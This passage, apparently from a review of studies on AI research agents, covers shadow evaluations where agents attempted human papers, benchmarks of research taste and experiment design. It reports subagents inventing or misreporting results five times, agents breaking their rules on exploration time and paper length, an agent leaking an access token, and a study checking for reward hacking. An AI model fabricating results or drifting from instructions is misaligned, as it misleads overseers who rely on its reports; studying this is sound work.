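Both human papers are now public, and both report positive results. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) approached the personas question using the "Big Five" traits of human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters, to strengthen or weaken each trait, and tested them on six models. Scaling up an adapter mostly increased its effect, and the effects of several adapters roughly added together.

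The traits also affected behaviour outside the training task, the claim the agent had abandoned. One Google model sounds increasingly frustrated when given impossible puzzles, and Baines and colleagues reduced this by lowering its neuroticism. The method has side effects, since even a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone noticeably changed how often a model apologised when it had been right.

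For the table question, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built an alarm from the model's internals.

1. Set aside some rows with known answers, called the anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions for a batch of new rows.
3. Briefly retrain the last part of the model with two aims: to stay correct on the anchor, and to contradict its own earlier predictions on the new rows.
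4. Measure the model's error on the anchor. If the new rows resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict and the error stays high. If the new rows are very different, the aims hardly interfere and the error falls.
5. Repeat the procedure on many batches known to be normal. Raise the alarm if the error for the new batch is lower than about 95% of the errors for normal batches.

The researchers tested the alarm on 14 datasets, seven with harmful shifts and seven with harmless ones. On TabICL, a model similar to TabPFN, the alarm went off for an average of 95% of harmful batches and stayed silent for 57% of harmless ones. A standard method that uses only the model's confidence also caught 95% of harmful batches, but stayed silent for 45% of harmless ones. On TabPFN itself, the new alarm caught an average of 77% of harmful batches and stayed silent for 47% of harmless ones.

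These figures refute the agent's general conclusion, though not by a wide margin. The agent was right that no alarm can detect a change in how the answers relate to the data when the data themselves look the same, and Nguyen and colleagues list this case as beyond their method too. They also prove that no alarm of their type can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The agent mistakenly treated six failed attempts as evidence about every possible method.

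### What the agents did well

The agents completed all the engineering, and the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was the OpenClaw fault. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of processor-hours, retrieved reviews by email, and produced complete, formatted papers. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews, despite the short reference lists, and both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas.

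Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw output and all the code the agents had saved, looking for reward hacking, meaning hidden or misrepresented experiments that made a paper's conclusions seem stronger. They found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. One agent created a security risk by saving an access token in its code repository.

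Some members of the team thought settling early for a negative result was close to reward hacking. The study's definition excludes this because the papers were not deceptive about what the agents had done.

### The five failure modes

From the logs, the study identifies five recurring failures.

1. Poor judgement about the bar for publishable research. The agents did not seem to know how much evidence a NeurIPS paper needs, and drew conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data. Their reviewing subagent was too generous as well, since it mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the human graders rejected outright.
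2. Uncreative responses to shortcomings in the research design. The agents had good ideas at the start. But when an experiment proved too weak, they did not redesign it, find another way to frame the question, or build a stronger test of the same idea.
3. Ineffective backtracking. A researcher can abandon a bad approach even without a better idea. The agents reran individual experiments but never restarted a project, although they could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.
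4. Poor resource awareness. The agents checked their budgets often but did not plan around them. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
5. Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time and paper length early on, then broke them. Only one of the two used its paid review.

### The repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol

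OpenClaw might have held back a capable model, so the team repeated the TabPFN project on the same budgets with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with the review.

The restarts helped little because this agent ran out of money instead of stopping early. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The agent used most of the money to test hypotheses and began to scale up its chosen solution only when little was left. It wrote the paper with the last few hundred dollars. The paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices, and the team judged that it made no new contribution.

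The agent also reproduced some of the good behaviour, registering its hypotheses in advance and honestly reporting a negative result. It did better than the Opus agent in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real shift. The study includes expert reviews only for the two Opus papers, so the verdict on this paper is the team's own.

### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the main runs, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper its grader rated at least a weak accept. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was 30%, though two people said 10% or less and one said 95%.

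Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity or judgement to cause a failure, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but the team found none.

The collaborators also gave a median 60% chance that an agent would meet a lower standard, either by answering the question in a new and defensible way or by impressing the grader without producing an acceptable paper. Whether the agents met this standard is debatable, because they impressed the graders with their literature reviews and a few minor findings but didn't answer either question.

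### Weaknesses of the study

Two papers are a very small sample. If an agent had a 30% chance of success on each, it would fail on both about half the time, since 0.7² = 0.49. Even with a 78% chance, it would fail on both about one time in twenty. The number of rejections is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on other questions. The low grades and the similarity of the failures across runs are stronger evidence. The team chose questions typical of leading AI conferences, and agents might do better on more routine research.

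The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa's review includes a side comment, marked as one to leave out of a real review, that the paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an independent reviewer could not have made. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, points out that the graders in this study marked the attempts only after the submissions existed. The graders used a standard form, but they had not decided in advance what would count as a good answer to each question.

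Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge them. The AI reviews partly support their judgment. The reviewing subagent had no human paper for comparison, and it raised many of the same objections, including the hand-picked traits and the weak basis for the TabPFN paper's negative claim. But it listed them among many minor complaints and never accepted anything, so it may reject every paper.

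The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer, which the study acknowledges may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The human researchers had an advantage because they wrote the questions after finding methods that worked, while the agents started without knowing whether an answer existed. Many reasonable projects also fail. This makes the negative results easier to excuse, but not the claim that no detector could work or the decision to stop exploring with days left.

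The scaffold may also have contributed to the failures. The OpenClaw fault forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. The team argues that the resets made little difference, because the papers were similarly poor even though one run had far more resets. Two runs are weak evidence for this, especially since the run with more resets received the lower grade. The Codex run is better evidence that the scaffold was not to blame, since it used a different one and failed in similar ways. But the team spent less time refining that scaffold, and eleven of the twelve forecasters had thought that a better one would or might rescue a failed run.

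The human researchers spent months on their papers and used far more computing power for training. The team replies that neither Opus agent used its full budget, and that the graders criticised the choice of experiments, not how many there were. The team expects more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is not imminent, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. Stephan Rabanser, a core team member, co-wrote the human TabPFN paper and helped review the agents' work. To limit the effect of such biases, the team recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews and survey answers. In August, the team was still withholding the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the human paper was not yet public.

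The collaborators also disagree about what went wrong. The study calls the problem a lack of creativity, while some coauthors see faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", where the agent got stuck on an early conclusion. The logs fit more than one account. Nguyen's main criticism is about a logical error, and an agent that avoided it might have kept looking for a detector without being any more creative.

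The same scaffold has worked well on a different kind of project. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), by many of the same researchers, describes an agent that used it to build and publish an iPhone app with only one avoidable human intervention. That agent ran on Opus 4.6, an older model than the one used here, so neither project length nor the scaffold alone seems enough to explain the failures.

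### Later models

The study did not test the strongest models of its time. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the team left it out of the main runs. Stronger models have appeared since, and by October Kanke could test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on proposing experiments. The team planned shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

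The closest later evidence comes from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), in which agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two other AI models reviewed the papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and judged them all good enough for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference. Meta's Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and would not have accepted any at a main conference. Both models rated the papers high for correctness and low for novelty and clarity. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the experiment's design. No human expert graded these papers, so their scores are not comparable with those from Africa and Nguyen.

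## Choosing a question and proposing experiments

In the two shadow evaluations, people supplied the questions. An agent that chooses its own question must judge, before it has any results, whether the answer would change what anyone does, whether someone has already published it, and whether the outcome is uncertain enough to justify the effort of running the experiment.

Uncertainty is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a full study costs $1,000 and is worth $3,000 if its hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. A small pilot experiment would reveal which. If the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, running the full study immediately has an expected profit of $500. Running the pilot first, and the full study only if the pilot succeeds, raises this to $1,000 before the cost of the pilot. If the chance is 99%, the pilot raises the expected profit only from $1,970 to $1,980,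 so a $15 pilot would not be worth running. The same is true if the hypothesis is almost certainly false.

### How rTaste works

Kanke's rTaste tests whether agents can make these judgements. It has five stages.

1. Choosing papers. Kanke picked seven papers on language processing that first appeared in August and September 2026, so that agents would find little follow-up work to repeat.
2. Proposing. Six models each read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. Each model did this once alone and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five.
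3. Committing. For each experiment, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, the closest existing work, and a threshold that the result would have to pass. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.
4. Running. Separate agents attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Kanke then reran their code on a clean machine.
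5. Judging. Two models searched for similar earlier work. Three models audited whether each experiment was valid and followed its plan, and rated its value from 0 to 3. Later, three models reviewed how obvious each idea was.

The agents proposed 415 experiments, and all but three produced a result. The judges considered 194 of them (47%) sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. On average, about three in five experiments from the four larger models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Teams did slightly better than single agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

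Models assigned all these labels, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. Kanke checked the auditors by having another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms on the originals, which is encouraging, though the test was small. The novelty labels are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 found no close earlier work for 387 of the experiments, while GPT-6.1 Sol found none for 298. An experiment counted as new only if neither model found close earlier work, so the count of 194 depends partly on how strict the stricter model was.

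### Obvious proposals

Kanke also asked each of the six models to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. Of the 415 proposals, 44% matched an experiment on these lists, even though the agents had searched the literature and knew that an experiment was useful only if its outcome was not obvious. About two-thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Jaffe and Sherburn report a similar result for scored tasks, where agents made progress through shallow and moderate optimisation rather than novel ideas.

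An obvious experiment can still be worth running. Checking a new paper's claims costs a few dollars, and somebody ought to do it. Proposing a routine check is a failure when the supervisor wanted a new direction and the agent presents the check as one. The supervisor can detect this with Kanke's method, by having several models list follow-ups from the paper alone and comparing the agent's proposals with those lists.

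It may also help to read an agent's proposals in reverse order, because the first was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. The choice of model matters too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. However, the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for experiments by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed closer to the paper.

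A supervisor can't rely on another model to screen out obvious ideas, because Kanke's auditors ranked the obvious follow-ups higher. rTaste's measure of value may favour obvious ideas for the same reason.

### Proposals that converge

An agent's list of proposed experiments can overlap with other agents' lists even when it looks varied and original by itself. One of Kanke's papers included an argument that its method was correct. In all eight runs of the four larger models, alone and in teams, the first experiment listed was the same check of that argument.

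Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured convergence on a much larger scale. They generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, using five agent designs and five models. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. They also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did, although the agents were instructed to be novel and, in one design, to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before". Switching models or agent designs didn't solve the problem, since ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers. Four of the five models were small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, had the widest gap.

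Proposals that differ from human work are not necessarily bad, since agents might find good ideas that people have missed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by comparing more than 90,000 agent proposals in four areas of AI with papers that people published in 2026. The agents could read only papers published up to the end of 2025. Human papers seldom share an idea with one another, so the study used the rate at which they do as the standard. On average, the agents' proposals overlapped with human papers at 18% of the human rate for ideas and 26% for cited literature.

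The agents found the same problems as people more often than the same solutions. One human paper dealt with models that are divided into "experts", only some of which are active at a time. These models lose time fetching experts from slow memory. The human researchers retrained the part that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent identified the same problem but left the model unchanged and proposed software to predict which experts it would need next. Another agent did propose retraining, so agents could find the better approach, but matches like this were rare. Letting agents write up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

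Zhong and colleagues then asked 11 reviewers to score a sample of proposals and papers without telling them which were which. The proposals scored only four points out of 100 lower than the papers on presentation, but 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, scoring 26 points below comparable papers on expected success, which suggests that most of these ideas were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time, so a low opinion of AI research could have affected their scores. The study also used mostly small or inexpensive models. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched human papers most often but got the worst reviews, so resemblance to human work is a poor measure of quality on its own.

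Supervisors can counter convergence by giving each agent a different topic and letting it see what the others have proposed. In one of the four areas, this raised the variety of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ideas from 17% to 53%, compared with 85% for human papers, but it hardly brought the ideas closer to what people went on to publish. The supervisor should at least compare proposals across agents to avoid running the same experiment eight times.

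### How agents rank their own ideas

Kanke measured forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for using the pass rate on the other papers as the forecast, so they could partly predict how their experiments would turn out.

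However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five plans, so the agent's literature search and work with the code had not measurably improved its forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a score of 0.179. A supervisor who needs a probability can easily ask several models and average their answers.

The rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and picking the first one written worked about as well. (The top-ranked experiment did better by three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15.) The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random one to be sound, valuable and new. It was more likely to pass its threshold, which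 suggests that agents partly preferred safe experiments.

If the supervisor runs only the top choice, nobody learns what the other experiments would have shown, so poor ranking goes unnoticed. In Kanke's study, this policy would have missed the auditors' favourite 62% of the time. Proposing and running all five experiments cost $15.31 on average for a single agent, so running the low-ranked ones is often cheaper than working out which to skip. When experiments cost more, the supervisor could run the top choice and one randomly chosen lower-ranked experiment, and record which does better. The agents in this study knew that every experiment would run, and they might rank more carefully if the ranking decided which ones ran. Careful ranking would matter in a long project, since Kirgis and colleagues found that agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

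The order of the options can also affect a model's choice between other people's ideas. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models a summary of a paper and two possible next steps, one from the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. They asked each question twice, swapping the options the second time. Depending on the model, between 12.5% and 28.7% of choices changed with the order. A supervisor can run the same test in seconds and ignore any preference that changes.

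The models' consistency doesn't show that their choices are good. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models chose the step the authors had not recommended, whichever order the two steps were shown in. This agreement may reflect a shared bias, or a weakness in the standard, since the authors' recommended step may not be the better one. In a small pilot with ten people, only 61% of answers favoured the authors' step.

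### Expert preference as a standard

Researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so it is difficult to test whether models can tell good ones from bad. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, and put much of their effort into finding cases where experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5.

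Four researchers scored each set alone. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised preferences held with strong confidence. Discussion alone did not help, and preferences held with medium or weak confidence still showed no clear agreement.

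The benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores and limits each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%. For some pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate can combine scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both.

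Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models were near chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% with little reasoning effort. The models Kanke tested in October are newer, so they might do better.

The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers who supplied the labels had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Some of the models' errors seem fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points. When the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

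Expert agreement limits what such a benchmark can measure. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and two researchers each find it independently with probability q. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 62%, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. On these assumptions, even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. The labels also cover only the clearest cases, whereas a supervisor has to decide the close ones too.

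Agreement is also low outside AI safety. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written ideas from 105 computer scientists, who agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Yet the resulting ranking of AI systems hardly changed when Chen and colleagues recalculated it using random halves of the researchers. Thousands of noisy judgments can show which system produces better ideas on average, even though one or two can't reliably identify the better of two ideas.

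A supervisor might instead use a model to reject flawed proposals before anyone runs them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals extracted from conference submissions and labelled using the original reviewers' soundness scores. The models approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Filtering at those rates would raise the share of sound proposals only from 58% to about 63%. A stricter prompt cut approval of unsound proposals to 20%, but also cut approval of sound ones to 36%. The original reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so the models may have had no way to spot some flaws. But when 12 researchers relabelled 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

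### Ideas before and after execution

Experts can also be wrong when they agree. In an earlier study, researchers rated a language model's ideas above those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether this advantage lasted once people carried out the ideas.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without saying who wrote it. A model had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

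| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every measure and finished behind on all of them. There is clear statistical evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more, but not that the human ideas were better in the end, because the final difference is not significant when each idea counts once.

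The reviewers' comments help explain the fall in scores. When they judged only the idea, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed small gains, missing comparisons and high costs. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in full. Six proposed human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. For both kinds of idea, the score before the experiments was generally a poor predictor of the score afterwards.

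The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and were all about new ways of prompting models. Current models may produce better ideas, but they also write more persuasively, and the study shows that a well-written proposal can easily mislead expert reviewers.

This strengthens the case for running experiments instead of debating them, if they are cheap to run. At the study's pay rates, each project cost roughly $2,700 in labour, while one of Kanke's small experiments cost about $3. Small experiments can only eliminate ideas whose weakness shows up early. They can't replace full projects, because an idea that needs weeks of training may fail a 45-minute test for reasons unrelated to its quality.

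*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated this approach for two problems whose solutions could be scored. The system turned hundreds of ideas into code, ran the code and gave the results back to the model. Using the results to guide the next batch worked much better than generating the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best. On one problem, this method raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of Stanford students.

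However, when the researchers used the results as a reward for training the model that proposed ideas, it converged on a few simple, easy-to-implement ideas. This improved its average idea but not its best one. A supervisor who judges agents by how many of their experiments succeed could encourage the same behaviour. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter thresholds, and only 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Across all six models, half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold were still informative about the hypothesis.

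## Designing experiments with and without a visible score

After settling on a question, an agent still has to choose its first experiment, read the result and decide what to run next. TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests how well agents adapt their plans, which rTaste did not do because Kanke's agents planned five experiments at once.

### How TasteVal works

The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes experiments in words but may not write or run code. A second agent, the Coder, builds and runs them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the human experts in the study directed the same Coder, so differences in score should come from the choice of experiments and not from programming skill.

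The tasks are private so that models can't train on them, but the paper includes an example. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally. The Researcher must decide how to filter out menus, spam and machine translations, and how often to repeat the scarce languages, since the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu.

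Each experiment has five steps.

1. The Researcher writes a description. In the paper's illustration, the first experiment is a simple baseline that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. This means repeating the Zulu text more than four times.
2. A monitoring model checks the description. It rejects any that dictate code, or that are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
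3. The Coder runs the experiment and scores the result on a validation set and on a hidden test set.
4. The Coder writes a report of what happened, without explanations or advice. Another monitor checks that the report doesn't reveal the test score.
5. The Researcher reads the report, including the validation score, and plans the next experiment.

While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch its training curves, ask another model about the Coder's progress, or cancel the experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor, or after 120 hours in total. The Researcher then gets the test score of the submission it chose as its best.

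Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, mostly with six attempts at each of the eight tasks. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard for comparison.

### Results

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. A model that needs half as much computing as the expert has a multiplier of 2, and a model that takes 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 4 has a multiplier of 0.1. The comparison uses the expert's best score, or the model's final score if the model never matches the expert's best.

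This comparison works badly for models much weaker or stronger than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references (GPT-4, the experts, and Claude Opus 5) and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They convert the results to a common scale using models that they compared with two of the references, so the figures for the newest models are partly indirect.

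The second measure is the final score after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a naive baseline gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
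| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

In the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

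The experts' one disadvantage was that the system was new to them. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. But rejected descriptions used no compute, and the experts had far fewer rejections by the end of their runs.

Separating the two roles made no clear difference to Opus 4.8's performance, even though the Researcher never sees the code. Its multiplier was 0.84 with a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs, a difference well within chance. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

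### Faster gains in efficiency than in final scores

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration.

A large gain in efficiency can produce a small gain in the final score because research on a scored task has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours of computing double, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 0.9 after 40 hours takes twice as long as the expert, so its efficiency multiplier is 0.5. Its successor also gains 0.1 per doubling but reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2 and its score after 40 hours is 1.1. Efficiency has quadrupled, while the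 final score has risen by only 22%.

Diminishing returns may also explain part of the acceleration. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score more than doubled but the multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the final score nearly doubled again and the multiplier rose sevenfold. An extra point near the expert's level saves many hours because the expert progresses most slowly there. Steady growth in scores can therefore look like accelerating growth in efficiency once models approach that level.

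The lack of acceleration in final scores is uncertain. The largest change in their trend fell on the same date as the change in efficiency, 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 12% of the time. Which measure matters more to someone deciding whether to use an agent depends on whether they want to save computing or get a better result. Opus 5.5 can probably match an expert's result with less than half the computing, but with the same computing its result is only about 14% better.

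### Repeats, bundles and cancelled experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also read transcripts of people and models at work. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which made it easier to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

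Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made a single change per experiment. Bundling makes it harder to drop a bad idea early. Suppose five one-hour runs test variants of one idea. An expert who ran the first alone and saw it fail could spend the other four hours, a tenth of the budget, on something else. A Researcher that bundles the runs gets its report only after all five finish.

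The cancellation rates fit this account. Experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5, 3% for Fable 5.1 and less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 typically cancelled only because of bugs, not because early results looked poor. Experts also followed the Coder's work more closely than the models did. Every expert asked about its progress, a median of 28 times per run. The models asked nothing in 31% of their runs and a median of four questions in the rest.

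Fable 5.1 still appears to have been more efficient than the experts, so these habits can't have hurt it much on TasteVal. One likely reason is that the tasks have little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each, random variation in training and scoring was only about a fifth as large as the usual change from one submission to the next, so a single run can detect a typical improvement. On a question where the effect is about as large as the noise, the same habits would produce false findings.

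Newer models keep making progress for longer. In 43% of its runs, Fable 5.1 improved on its chosen submission after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution.

### Known methods in new combinations

To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5 to search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen submissions into four classes.

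- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published parts, each used much as its authors described.
- Modified: at least one borrowed part has a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one structural part does not exist in the literature.

Fable 5 labelled none of the 540 submissions Invented. It also labelled about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most efficient tenth of runs and found no inventions. The more efficient runs relied less on tuning. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from runs above 0.5 were Composed.

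The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. None were inventions either, so the count of zero doesn't distinguish models from people on these tasks. But there were only about two dozen expert submissions, and if one in ten expert submissions were an invention, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. The tasks may also give researchers little reason to invent anything, since 40 hours on one processor is a short time to develop a new method, and combining known methods well already raises the score.

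### More thinking and better predictions

Models designed better experiments when they thought for longer. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the scaffold so that, while an experiment ran, Opus 5 had to generate at least 200,000 tokens of thought and output before it could sit idle, unless the experiment finished sooner.

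On six tasks, the extra thinking made Opus 5 about 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. But the model's behaviour changed in ways that address the weaknesses in the transcripts. It often wrote down a numerical prediction and stopping conditions for each experiment, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. A supervisor could require predictions and stopping conditions, although the study did not test whether they help without the extra thinking.

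Good predictions save computation by letting researchers skip experiments whose results are already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately on 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. For each one, a model read the description and the run's previous results, then predicted the validation score. They divided the prediction's error by the average change between successive scores earlier in that run. If the scores had been changing by an average of 0.02 and the prediction missed by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5.

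Predicting no change from the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because scores vary between identical experiments. Models have closed about half of this gap, but the error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year. This slow, steady decline suggests that better prediction isn't the main reason for the recent jump in efficiency. An agent that skips experiments also has to detect when its predictions are unreliable, and Kanke cites earlier studies in which coding agents were overconfident about their own success.

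### Whether TasteVal measures taste

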